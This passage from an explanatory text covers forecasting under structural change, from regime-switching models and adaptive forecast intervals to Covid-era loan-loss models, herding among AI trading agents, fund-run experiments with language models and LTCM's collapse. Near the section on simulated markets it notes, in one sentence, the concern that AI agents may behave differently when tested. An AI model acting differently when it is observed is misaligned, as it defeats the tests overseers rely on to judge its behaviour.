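A firm should test its monitor on past data, as it would test a model. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (2026) recommends sorting alarms into three groups: true detections within a set time after a change, repeats of the same detection, and false alarms. Without a separate group for repeats, a monitor that raised an alarm on five days of the same freeze would appear to have raised four false alarms.

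### Models with more than one regime

An analyst can also build changes of regime into the forecasting model itself. The economist James Hamilton, who popularised this approach, applied it to US national output after the Second World War in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (1989). His model switches between regimes of growth and decline, and nobody directly observes which one the economy is in. He found that the switches recur as part of the business cycle and could be used to define recessions objectively. He also found that a typical recession permanently lowered the level of output by about 3%.

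In a simple version, the outcome y on day t depends on the previous outcome and on a constant c that differs between regimes:

y(t) = c(regime) + φ × y(t−1) + random error

The model also includes the probability of moving from each regime to the other. The analyst estimates all these numbers from past data, then updates the probability of each regime as new outcomes arrive.

Regimes can differ in volatility too. Suppose daily share returns average zero and have a standard deviation of 1% in a calm regime and 3% in a turbulent one. A calm day leads to a turbulent one 1% of the time, and a turbulent day leads to another turbulent one 95% of the time. If the probability of turbulence was 2% yesterday, then before today's trading it is

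0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.9%

Shares then fall by 4%. Under the normal curve, a fall that large is about 400 times as likely in the turbulent regime as in the calm one, so the probability of turbulence rises to 92%. After a 2% fall, it would have risen only to 5.5%. A model like this can therefore react within a day if the new conditions resemble a regime it already contains.

But the probabilities of the regimes in the model always add up to 100%, even when none of them fits. If shares fell by 15%, the model would give a probability of almost 100% to the turbulent regime, even though a fall that large should almost never occur in it. The model would then forecast a standard deviation of 3% for tomorrow, with far more confidence than is justified. The analyst can guard against this by checking how likely the day's outcome was under all the regimes combined, and raising an alarm if it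 was very unlikely.

Adding more regimes doesn't solve the problem, because each one needs data. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, notes that most applications use only two or three, since records contain few switches. He also distinguishes the probability of a regime on a given date, based on data up to then, from a "smoothed" probability that also uses later data. A chart of smoothed probabilities usually shows crises more clearly, but it relies on data that forecasters didn't have at the time.

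### Intervals that widen after misses

A forecast interval is a range that should contain the outcome at a stated rate, such as 90%. *Conformal prediction* sets the width of this range from past errors. If 90% of a grid operator's past errors were below 4 GW, its interval is the forecast plus or minus 4 GW. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the tail of the error distribution, but it relies on future errors being like past ones.

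Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, relaxed this assumption with a one-line rule:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, say 10%, and α(t) is the setting in use on day t. That day's interval is just wide enough to cover a share 1 − α(t) of past errors. err(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers α(t) by 0.9γ, which widens the next interval, while a hit raises it by 0.1γ. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which pulls the long-run miss rate towards 10%.

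With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take the setting from 0.10 to 0.055, then 0.010, then −0.035. The interval first covers 94.5% of past errors, then 99%. Once the setting is below zero, the interval becomes unbounded and stays that way for the next seven days. Every outcome falls inside it, but a grid operator can't schedule power plants using a forecast that allows any level of demand. With γ = 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès used, the interval becomes unbounded only after 23 misses in a row, and a trading firm may have lost its capital by then.

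If the first setting is 0.1, the method's miss rate over T days is guaranteed to be within (0.9 + γ)/(γT) of the target, however the data change. For γ = 0.005 and one trading year of 250 days, this margin is 72 percentage points, so with a 10% target the guarantee rules out only miss rates above 82%. After 20 years the margin is 3.6 points. With γ = 0.05, it is 7.6 points after one year. These are worst cases, and actual results are usually far better. However, the guarantee covers only the average miss rate, so a model with 25 misses in 250 days meets the 10% target even if all 25 came in the five weeks of a crash.

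Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of share-price volatility. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company that the government took over in 2008, intervals with a fixed setting failed badly during the crisis, while the adaptive ones stayed close to 90% coverage. But Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over periods of 500 trading days, so the adaptive intervals could have missed on every trading day of the worst ten weeks and still scored 90%.

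### Reacting faster

A weakness of the rule is that it counts a narrow miss and an enormous one equally. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, use the size of the miss instead. They divide each error by the error that the original model led its users to expect, and call the result e. They then multiply the width of the next interval by a factor s, which a standard volatility model called GARCH updates each period:

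new s² = ω + a × e² + b × old s²

For example, if ω = 0.05, a = 0.20, b = 0.75 and s starts at 1, an error twice the expected size makes the next interval 26% wider. An error five times the expected size would instead make it 2.4 times as wide.

Cho and Matteson tested this on three time-series foundation models, Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM. The models' own 80% intervals often contained about 80% of outcomes on average, but for bicycle rentals in Washington they contained fewer than 60% in some periods. For electricity demand in New York State, one to four steps ahead, the share of outcomes inside Chronos's intervals over 100 forecasts typically differed from 80% by 8.0 percentage points. The correction reduced this gap to 5.7 points, while adaptive conformal inference increased it to 15.4. Adding an adaptive method can therefore make the intervals less accurate, so planners should test it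 against the unadjusted intervals. The correction's advantage was smaller for 95% intervals and longer horizons, so the evidence for it is weakest for extreme outcomes.

Reactions can also be slow because old errors come from an out-of-date version of the forecasting model. In *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), Jungbin Jun and Ilsang Ohn revise earlier forecasts as new data arrive, then recalculate the errors. After a shift, this brings the miss rate back to its target sooner than updating only future forecasts.

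Some changes have dates that are known in advance. On 1 October 2021, Australia's electricity market began settling trades every five minutes. In *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, Li (2026) reports that a 90% forecast interval based on errors from before the change, and never updated, contained only 51.5% of outcomes over the next 400 days. For someone who must act on the next forecast, Li recommends discarding the old errors on the announced date and starting again. When Li tested this with a large simulated break, the chance that the 50th interval after the break contained the outcome was on average 3.5 percentage points from the target, compared with 5.2 for the best method that did not use the date.

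Starting again makes the intervals worse if little has changed. When Li restarted them after each of 38 interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, they did worse than all five methods that ignored the dates. In the Australian case, even the best method was 45 points from its target at the 50th forecast, which suggests that conditions kept changing after the announced date. An unannounced shock is harder still to handle, because the firm must first detect the break.

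### Covid and the banks' loan models

US unemployment rose from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.7% in April, a change that was obvious without a statistical test. According to Canals-Cerdá, professional forecasters' largest average error in predicting unemployment a year ahead was about 4 percentage points before the pandemic and reached 9 during it.

By the second quarter of 2020, most large US banks had recently adopted a new accounting rule, CECL (current expected credit loss). Under this rule, when a bank makes a loan, it must set money aside for the losses it expects over the loan's whole life. The amount therefore came to depend more on economic forecasts and on the models that estimate losses from them. Risk.net reported in *Strange new world of Covid economics upends loan-loss models* that the models forecast a wave of defaults, and that the largest banks set aside $252.1 billion that quarter,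 then revised the amount down.

US credit card delinquencies fell in 2020 instead of rising, as they had in past recessions. Becnel (2021), in *Credit Card Delinquencies Decline and Defaults Remain Resistant to the Pandemic*, credits federal relief and lenders' willingness to postpone payments. The share of loans that US banks wrote off, already close to a record low, fell further. Governments had given so much help because the slump was severe, and as a result even a model with a perfect unemployment forecast would have been wrong about defaults.

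Sengupta and Wheeler (2024), in *Credit card loss forecasting*, reconstructed the failure. They used monthly account data from the largest US card banks for 2008 to 2018 to build models of the kind those banks typically used, then applied them to 2019 to 2021. Two changes greatly reduced the errors. The first was adding measures of the economy other than jobs. deRitis (2020), in *COVID-19 Broke My Credit Loss Model*, had drawn a similar lesson in August 2020, noting that other kinds of income matter when governments send people money. The second was making the models respond to lasting movements in the economy rather than brief ones. A twelve-month average of unemployment, for example, rises only to 6% if the rate is 4% for nine months and then 14%, 12% and 10%.

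According to *Credit card loss forecasting*, these changes did little harm to forecasts for earlier years, including the recession that began in 2007. But the researchers chose the changes after seeing what had gone wrong in 2020, so the pandemic is not an independent test of them. The earlier recession also suited a model that responds only to lasting movements, because unemployment rose fairly slowly and stayed high. In a sudden slump without government support, the same model would respond late.

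Some banks in Britain had trouble too. In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of them said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models (Bank of England, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, 2021), and only 8% reported an improvement (Bholat, Thew and Gharbawi, *How Has the Covid-19 Crisis Impacted the Use of Machine Learning*, 2021). The survey relied on the banks' own judgement and did not measure the size of the harm. It also doesn't show that machine learning did worse than traditional models, which Bholat and colleagues say needed recalibrating as well.

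In 2021 the error appeared to reverse. Economies recovered quickly, and the models that had forecast too many losses now forecast fewer than lenders thought likely. *From one extreme to another*, also from Risk.net, reports that banks changed the outputs by hand to keep more money in reserve. Canals-Cerdá found the same caution in the public reports of ten large US banks. The banks worried that government support had only delayed the losses, but write-offs stayed very low through 2022. The 2020 forecasts were clearly too high, but the evidence that the 2021 forecasts were too low is mostly the lenders' opinion at the time.

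### After the alarm

An alarm does not show whether a change will last. Canals-Cerdá, drawing on the econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon, distinguishes a single extreme event from a lasting shift in the relationships a model uses, and notes that the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Retraining a good model on a brief event can make it worse, but ignoring a lasting shift leaves a bad model in use.

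The alarm may also be false. Suppose the risk manager's miss rate jumps to 30% in one ten-day window out of 100. An alarm at three misses would then be right only about 35% of the time, even though it rarely sounds in normal conditions. That is enough to justify a cheap, easily reversed step, such as cutting trading limits for a week, but probably not enough to justify rebuilding the model.

The natural response to a lasting shift is to retrain the model. Canals-Cerdá found that loss models improved significantly once their training data included some data from the new conditions. But those data are scarce at first. If a lender adds three new months to five years of old data and weights them equally, the new months make up less than 5% of the total and hardly change the model. If it trains on the new months alone, the model has little data to learn from. Canals-Cerdá recommends using simple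 models for separate groups of borrowers, because a bank can re-estimate such models quickly, and comparing several versions during a crisis.

Some banks did the opposite and dropped the pandemic data. A good argument for this is that a model trained on 2020 could learn that mass unemployment is harmless, which would be dangerous in a recession without generous government support. But *Forecasting Credit Card Portfolio Losses in the Great Recession* found that models trained on periods without a serious downturn could severely underestimate losses in one. Before deleting data, an analyst should ask whether the shock produced a relationship that is unlikely to recur or just an unusually large loss. In the second case, deleting the data would remove examples of severe losses that the model needs.

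An *overlay* is a documented manual correction to a model's output. If a model forecasts losses of 8% and the bank thinks government aid will prevent two fifths of them, the bank applies an overlay of −3.2 points and uses 4.8%. Banks relied heavily on overlays in 2020 because they could apply them within days and include news that was not in the data. *Adjusting loss forecasts for the impacts of government assistance and loan forbearance* proposes a disciplined version, which treats the uncorrected forecast as an upper bound (the losses that might have occurred without help) and estimates the effect of the help separately.

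Canals-Cerdá objects that heavy use of overlays exposes a weakness in the system when confidence in it matters most. Overlays are also hard to control, and whether people's corrections improve forecasts is a separate question. At a minimum, a bank should record the forecast with and without the overlay, the reason for the overlay and its expiry date. Otherwise a correction made for 2020 may still be in place in 2022, and nobody will be able to tell whether it helped.

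A firm can also *fall back on a simpler rule* until it understands what has happened. In the earlier lender backtest, switching from the model to a rule that repeats last month's losses raises the average error by 0.4 million in an ordinary month and lowers it by 6 million in a crisis month. If the harm is proportional to the error, the lender should switch whenever it thinks the chance of a crisis month is above about 6%, so even an alarm that is wrong two times out of three can justify switching. The lender needs to choose and test the rule beforehand and decide what evidence would justify going back to the model. Otherwise it may switch back and forth with every good or bad week.

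The last option is to *stop*, which makes sense when a wrong decision could ruin the firm and making none would only cost money, as when a fund's trading program starts losing money in a way that nobody can explain. It is also a reasonable response to an unbounded forecast interval. A lender can stop automatic approvals and send applications to its staff, though they may not be able to handle the volume. A grid operator has to keep the power on, so if it stops using the forecast, it will need another basis for ordering reserve capacity that same day.

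## When many firms rely on similar models

A single fund can usually cut its positions after an alarm without much effect on the market. But if fifty funds use similar monitors and hold similar shares, their alarms may sound on the same day, and all fifty will be looking for buyers at once.

Suppose a fund holds shares worth 100 million, and its risk model requires it to sell a fifth of them whenever the price falls 5%. If every 100 million of sales lowers the price by 0.5%, the fund's sale of 20 million lowers it by only 0.1%. But if fifty funds hold the same shares and follow the same rule, they sell a total of 1 billion and the price falls another 5%, which triggers the rule again. Each fund may have backtested the rule carefully, but it used a price history in which the other 49 were not selling.

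Something like this happened in the stock market crash of 1987. Many US pension funds were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that limited losses by selling share-index futures as prices fell. This could work for one fund, because other investors would buy. On 19 October many funds tried to sell at once and there were too few buyers. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash those sales caused. Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland argued in 1990 that the sales did so much damage partly because other investors mistook them for a sign of bad news.

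*Herding* means that many actors make the same move at once, because they imitate each other or use similar models. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make it more common. Firms tend to adopt the designs that work best, and many buy the same data from vendors such as Bloomberg and LSEG. Regulation also requires them to collect similar data. The largest banks can afford to build their own systems, while mid-sized ones have to choose from a few suppliers. The result could be a "risk monoculture", in which firms that look different have the same view of risk. When views differ, some firms buy what others sell, which helps the market absorb a shock.

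This plausibly explains how models become alike, but similar models don't always lead to similar trades. Two banks with the same software may hold opposite positions. Firms with different models may sell at the same time because they borrowed against the same shares and their lenders want the money back.

### Run or stay

Danielsson and Uthemann use a simple game to show how AI might make runs more likely. Each investor either runs, by selling or withdrawing money, or stays. The number θ (theta) measures the financial system's resilience, and a crisis occurs if the share of investors who run is at least θ. If θ is 0.4, for example, a crisis occurs when 40% or more of investors run.

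| | Crisis | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | −c | b − c |

Here c is the cost of staying, such as the interest on a loan that finances the position, and b is the reward if no crisis occurs. An investor who puts the chance of no crisis at q expects to gain qb − c by staying, so staying is worthwhile if q is greater than c/b. With a cost of 1 and a reward of 2, staying is worthwhile if the investor thinks a crisis is less likely than not.

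That chance depends on what everyone else does. Investors don't know θ exactly, and each has a slightly different estimate of it. An investor on the borderline between running and staying can't tell whether the others' estimates are higher or lower. In the standard theory of such games, this investor treats every share of runners from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the chance that the share is below θ is θ. The borderline is therefore at θ* = c/b, and a crisis occurs whenever the system's resilience θ is below θ*.

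Danielsson and Uthemann then add a difference in speed. A share μ of the investors are AI systems, whose attempts to get out always succeed. The rest are people, who succeed with probability p. A person who fails to get out is in the same position as one who stayed. If everybody tries to run, the share that gets out is therefore (1 − μ)p + μ, and the threshold shrinks in proportion:

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

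The table shows the threshold when c/b is 0.5.

| Chance that a person gets out (p) | No AI | Half AI | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If p is 0.6 and every level of resilience between 0 and 1 is equally likely, replacing all the people with AI raises the chance of a crisis from 30% to 50%. These numbers only illustrate the formula, since nobody has measured p or c/b for a real market.

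The bottom row shows that the whole effect comes from speed. When people can get out as reliably as AI systems, the number of AI investors makes no difference. In this game, slow people protect the system because those who want to leave but can't get out keep holding their assets. The formula doesn't include how similar the AI systems are, so a market of fast systems with a thousand different designs would have the same threshold as one in which they were all identical.

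The game also makes the strong assumption that AI systems always succeed in exiting, even when every investor is an AI system. Depositors can all send withdrawal orders within minutes, but someone who wants to sell shares needs a buyer. If AI systems succeeded only 60% of the time when they all tried to exit at once, the threshold would return to 0.30. On the other hand, the game gives no reward for getting out first. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that in real markets the first to sell get better prices and the last may go bankrupt, so speed could matter more than the formula suggests.

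Changes in c/b can also move the threshold. With no AI, raising c/b from one half to two thirds lifts the threshold from 0.30 to 0.40, as much as replacing half the people with AI does. A rise in borrowing costs could raise c/b that much in a week.

### Better information and shared information

AI may also estimate the system's resilience more accurately than people do. In the game, this doesn't change the threshold, but it makes runs more abrupt. Suppose all the investors are AI, so that the threshold is 0.50, and their estimates are wrong by up to 0.10 in either direction. If resilience is 0.55, a quarter of them run and the system survives. If it falls to 0.45, three quarters run and there is a crisis. With errors of no more than 0.01, nobody runs at 0.55 and everybody runs at 0.45. This avoids some needless selling, but a supervisor could no longer rely on a partial run as a warning.

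Similarity matters when investors have the same information. If everyone knows that resilience is exactly 0.40, each investor should stay if they expect the others to stay and run if they expect the others to run. Either outcome can then occur, and a rumour might decide which. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI systems trained on the same data will give more weight to shared information and less to information that only one of them has, which makes this kind of run more likely.

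They suggest that central banks could prevent some runs by committing in advance to lend or buy automatically once prices fall by a set amount. An AI system with this information would have no reason to bet on a larger fall. The commitment would have to be credible, though, and traders who counted on the central bank's help might take larger positions.

Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI to make ordinary days calmer and crises worse. If they are right, the calm would make everyone's data less informative about rare, extreme outcomes. But each investor in the game makes only one decision, so the game can't show how prices change from day to day.

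### AI investors in a fund run

Theory can't settle how AI systems behave in a run, so researchers have started to put them in one. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 working paper from the European Central Bank, simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could take their money out early. An investor who left received 1. To pay out 1, the fund had to sell assets worth 1.25, at the expense of those who stayed. If W investors left, each of the others received

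(50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W) × 2θ

Here θ measures the strength of the economy. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 when nobody leaves, exactly 1 when 20 investors leave, and 0.79 when the other 29 leave. Leaving is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above 0.77. In between, the right choice depends on what the others do.

The researchers compared two kinds of AI. *Q-learning* is a simple form of learning by trial and error, of a type that trading firms already use. Each investor kept a score for leaving and another for staying, and after each decision it updated the score for the action it had taken:

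new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × payoff

It usually chose the action with the higher score but sometimes chose one at random, which it did less often as the 500,000 rounds went on. The other investors were copies of DeepSeek's R1 language model, which received a description of the game and reasoned about what to do.

When the payoff from staying was predictable, the Q-learning investors did fairly well. They all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. Anand and colleagues then made the payoff random. With probability θ the fund returned 2, and otherwise it defaulted and those who stayed received nothing. The average payoff was still 2θ, so an investor who cares only about the average should ignore the change. But the Q-learning investors now left in large numbers even when θ was well above 0.77, and they switched to staying only at about 0.85.

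The researchers attribute this to the *hot stove effect*, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody is leaving, so staying pays 1.6 on average. Five defaults in a row would cut an investor's score for staying from 1.6 to 0.94, below the 1 it gets for leaving. The chance of five in a row is about one in 3,000, but it will probably happen in several thousand rounds. The investor then leaves, and because it seldom tries staying again, the low score goes uncorrected. Each departure also makes staying less profitable for the others. Once the other 29 have gone, staying pays only about 1.05 on average, so an investor would gain little by relearning to stay.

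Several changes reduced the problem without removing its cause. When investors that stayed got back 0.75 in a default, with the same average return, the switch moved to below 0.77. Investors that gave less weight to each new payoff stayed longer, and the slowest learners hardly left at all during the experiment, though the researchers think they eventually would have. Investors that kept experimenting would learn more accurate averages, but experiments cost a real firm money.

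These defaults were more common than the shocks that worry risk managers. At levels of θ between 0.77 and 0.85, where the investors were clearly wrong to leave, the fund defaulted in 15% to 23% of rounds. A program trained on data with no defaults would make the opposite mistake and stay too often.

The language-model investors almost ignored the default risk, because they calculated the average payoff and compared it with 1. They had trouble coordinating in the middle range of θ, where some left and others stayed. At θ = 0.55, some stayed, writing that the others would choose the outcome best for everyone. Others left because they prepared for the worst case or assumed that the rest were equally likely to leave or stay. A partial exit can do less harm than a full run. At θ = 0.6, if half of the 30 investors leave, those who stay still receive 1.07. But a fund manager would find it hard to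 predict how much cash to keep ready.

All 30 language-model investors used the same model and instructions, with randomness set as low as possible, but tiny numerical differences between runs still led them to reason differently. The Q-learning investors learned separately but ended up making the same choice, because they had all learned from the same market. The number of firms using a given model may therefore be a poor guide to how many will sell together.

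When each language-model investor received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ instead of the true figure, their reasoning became much more alike. They all chose to leave if their estimate was below a threshold, much as the theory predicts. Many explicitly identified the problem as one from the theory of such games, which they would be less likely to do if the information came from a messy stream of news. The researchers expect beliefs to vary more if a plain-language description leaves out how the estimates were produced.

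The experiment used only one language model and never mixed the two kinds of AI. It also compared both kinds with theory rather than with people, so it can't show whether a fund would be safer with human investors.

### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, compares language models with people. It repeats an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published in 2009, in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal that was right 70% of the time, saw the earlier trades and the current price, and chose what to do for each possible signal. Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four language models: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

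In the basic version, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so a trader should always have bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one. The AI traders did this in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the person setting the price was unsure whether there was any news and changed the price too little. There, the AI traders followed their signals in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. Across the two versions, people ignored their signals and traded in a fixed direction in about 20% of decisions. The AI traders did so in at most 9%, and in those cases they traded against the crowd.

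That is good evidence that these models imitate other traders less than people do, but it is not especially reassuring, because in most cases the models failed to learn from earlier trades. One model bought at a price of 15.52 despite a bad signal, because it calculated that an asset with a 30% chance of being worth 100 was worth 30. Earlier traders had mostly been selling, and a trader who took the price as a fair summary of their information would have valued the asset at about 7.

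In the version with the slow-moving price, the AI traders also missed profits by never following others, which would have been the more profitable choice in over a third of decisions. When Hansen and Lee told them when herding was profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 in the experiment's currency. A firm that tunes its system for profit might therefore cause it to herd, removing the independence that made it look safe.

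When red stood for good news and green for bad, the older of the two Claude versions traded the wrong way every time, even though the instructions explained the colours. The newer version was unaffected. If many firms used the older version, they could all make the same mistake without copying each other.

The experiment can't test that danger, because each trader received a separately drawn signal. A shared signal makes traders' mistakes coincide, as a shared assumption does for a bank's models. If 100 traders follow separate signals that are each right 70% of the time, the chance that more than half are wrong is less than one in 10,000. If they all rely on one such signal, they have a 30% chance of all being wrong. Hansen and Lee accept that firms using the same models is a relevant concern, but say it isn't the focus of their work. Their result is about imitation, so it doesn't contradict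 Danielsson and Uthemann's warning about shared information.

The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make better use of earlier trades. That would probably raise their profits, but it could also make them herd more.

### Losses at Chinese quantitative funds

Quantitative funds, or quants, choose their trades with statistical models. Many Chinese quants had done well by holding shares in small companies. In the weeks before the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2024, those shares fell much faster than the shares of large companies, which state-backed investors were buying. Some quants had sold index futures as protection, but the indices fell less than the shares they held, so the gains on the futures didn't cover their losses. Others had borrowed heavily and had to sell shares in the falling market to repay their loans.

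On 19 February, the first trading day after the holiday, Lingjun Investment, a large quantitative trading firm, sold 2.57 billion yuan of shares within a minute of the market opening. The Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges suspended it from trading for three days.

This is the better of the two Chinese examples of crowding, because many funds owned similar shares and the losses were concentrated in those shares. It is weaker evidence about shared models, because the funds might have independently noticed that small companies outperformed, which an investor could have seen with a spreadsheet. When the shares fell, borrowing forced the funds to sell, and it would have done so however they had picked their shares. Lingjun's sale shows how much a single program can sell in a minute, but not that other firms' programs made the same decision.

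Quants lost heavily again in July 2026. A fund run by High-Flyer, whose founder also set up DeepSeek, lost 15.7% in the week to 17 July. Its index fell more than 12% in the same week, so over three quarters of the loss came from the market rather than the fund's models. The fund did worse than its index by less than 3.7 percentage points.

Even the loss that remains after subtracting the index's fall may not come from crowding. A portfolio of shares that usually move 1.3 times as much as the index would have lost about as much as the fund did. The fund's models may also have made a mistake that no other fund made. But subtracting the index's fall could also hide some crowding. If quants selling the same shares helped push the index down, they caused part of the 12% fall.

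An investigator would need to know what each fund held, when it sold and whether its model or its lender prompted the sale to show that shared models caused either episode. Ideally, they would also compare funds that had similar holdings but different models. The same applies to the hedge-fund losses of October 2026. Danielsson and Uthemann propose a register of the AI systems that financial firms use for critical functions, and Anand and colleagues want supervisors to collect data on the types of AI and how firms train them. Either proposal would help to identify common models, but not common holdings, which seem to have mattered more in February 2024.

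### What a firm can check for itself

A fund can't see its rivals' positions, but it can look for signs that it shares them. For example, it can subtract the index return from its own weekly returns and from those of similar funds, then check whether the remainders move together. If they do, especially in bad weeks, the funds probably hold similar positions. The fund can also ask a vendor how many clients use the same model to trade in the same market.

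It should then recalculate its losses on the assumption that the others will sell too. In the earlier example, a fund that sells its whole 100 million holding alone lowers the price by 0.5%, so it sells at an average of about 0.25% below the starting price and loses 250,000. If fifty funds sell 5 billion between them at the same steady rate, the price falls 25%, the average sale is 12.5% below the starting price, and each fund loses 12.5 million. The assumption that prices fall in proportion to sales is crude, and fifty is a guess, but it is a better guess than assuming that the fund will sell alone.

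The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a short summary of the fund-run experiment, suggests that financial institutions may need to know whether and how their customers use AI tools. A fund manager whose own models are unusual could still face a run if most of its investors take advice from the same few chatbots.

### Simulating a market of AI agents

Real episodes are rare and hard to interpret, so central banks have begun to simulate them. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI and called for AI-specific stress tests. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She described work with other countries' authorities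 on simulations to find out when AI trading agents might herd and so make a crisis worse. The work could also explore whether firms should design agents to take account of public goals as well as profit.

The letter gives no results. In *Agents of change*, a June speech, Breeden (2026) named the partners as Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Their Project Logos observes language-model agents in a simulated market. She said the Bank of England had already run multi-round stress simulations, in which firms responded to each other's actions, and that AI should change how it runs them.

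In a simulation, researchers can vary one thing at a time, which they can't do in a real market. They could give every agent the same model but different data, then the same data but different models, and see which setup makes the agents sell together. They could also slow down half the agents to test Danielsson and Uthemann's claim about speed, or limit the number of buyers to test the assumption that fast agents can always exit their positions.

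But the size of a simulated crash depends heavily on what the designers assume about buyers, borrowing and the effect of sales on prices. Agents may also behave differently when tested, a problem with some AI models that Breeden raised in her speech. Researchers could check the simulation against a known episode, such as February 2024, when small Chinese shares fell while large ones held up.

Autonomous trading agents are still mostly a future danger. According to Breeden's letter, the evidence suggests that financial firms have not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatens the whole system, but that risk is likely to increase, possibly rapidly. In June Breeden said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Even then, firms could end up trading alike if many of them ask similar systems the same research question and act on the answer.

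## Limiting what a wrong forecast can cost

A fund can decide in advance how much to own and how much of it to buy with borrowed money, though it can't stop its rivals from selling. A manufacturer ordering parts or a company buying houses can make the same choices. The loss from a wrong forecast is roughly the error multiplied by the size of the commitment, and a firm has far more control over the commitment. Many firms give up some of that control by letting a risk model set the size of their positions.

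### How calm markets raise exposure

*Leverage* is the ratio of a fund's assets to its own capital. A fund that has 100 million of capital and borrows 300 million can buy 400 million of assets, which gives it a leverage of 4. If those assets fall by 10%, the fund loses 40% of its capital.

Suppose a fund caps its one-day 99% value-at-risk at 10% of its capital and calculates it from the normal curve, under which losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days. If σ is the daily volatility (the standard deviation of returns), the highest leverage the cap allows is

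0.10 / (2.33 × σ)

| Daily volatility | Highest leverage | Capital lost in a 5% fall | Capital lost in a 12% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6 | 43% | 103% |
| 1.0% | 4.3 | 21% | 52% |
| 1.5% | 2.9 | 14% | 34% |

The fund follows the same rule in every row, but a 12% fall that starts from calm conditions wipes it out and costs its lenders money too. The rule works while conditions stay calm, but it fails more often than the normal curve implies because of fat tails.

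The rule also makes the fund sell after it has lost money. At a leverage of 8.6, a 5% fall leaves the fund with 57% of its capital and raises its leverage to 14.3. If volatility has also risen from 0.5% to 1.5%, the cap allows only 2.9, so the fund has to sell 80% of what it owns.

One remedy is to set a minimum for the volatility estimate. With a minimum of 1.5%, the fund's leverage never exceeds 2.9, but its profit is lower in calm years. If the assets earn 3% a year after interest, the fund makes about 9% on its capital, compared with 26% at a leverage of 8.6. After ten such years with all profits reinvested, 1 million has grown to 2.3 million in the cautious fund and 9.9 million in the other. A 12% fall in the assets then leaves 1.5 million in the first and nothing in the second. But many investors would have left the cautious fund long before the fall, and those who withdrew their profits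 from the other fund every year might not regret investing in it.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a US hedge fund (a lightly regulated fund for wealthy and institutional investors) whose partners included famous financial economists. In much of its trading, it bought securities that looked cheap and bet against similar ones that looked expensive, expecting the price gaps to narrow. It earned about 40% in both 1995 and 1996 and a little under 20% in 1997, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a US government report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets.

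At the end of 1997, LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to its investors, which cut its capital to $4.8 billion. It apparently kept its positions as large as before, so its leverage rose by more than half. By the end of August 1998 it had over $125 billion of assets, 26 times its capital at the start of the year.

On 17 August, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets, and price gaps that LTCM expected to narrow grew wider in many markets at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, or 44% of its remaining capital. LTCM had said that it was about as risky as an unleveraged investment in the S&P 500 share index, which fell about 15% in the same month.

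The President's Working Group found that LTCM's models had underestimated both its risk and the effect of its own positions on markets. Risk models across the industry relied on data from more stable periods and gave a low probability to simultaneous losses in different markets. LTCM held positions in many countries, but most of them were versions of the same bet. It also couldn't close its positions quickly, because in a few futures markets it held well over a tenth of all outstanding contracts.

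Returning the $2.7 billion was a decision by LTCM's managers, though, not a result of its models. If LTCM had kept that money and held the same positions, it would have ended August with about $5.0 billion instead of $2.3 billion, and with leverage of about 25 instead of 54. It might still have needed help, since it lost heavily again in September, but it would have had more time to find a buyer or reduce its positions. Instead, 14 of the firms it traded with put in $3.6 billion in late September and took 90% of the fund.

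Lenders could also have imposed a limit. In *Long-Term Capital Management*, a 1999 report to Congress, the General Accounting Office blamed weak credit controls at banks and brokers for letting the fund become so large and so indebted. Most of them held collateral against what LTCM currently owed them, but not against what it might owe after a large price move. The President's Working Group also pointed out that a firm that leaves extreme events out of its risk model still decides, by default, how much capital to hold against them.

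### Leverage without a model

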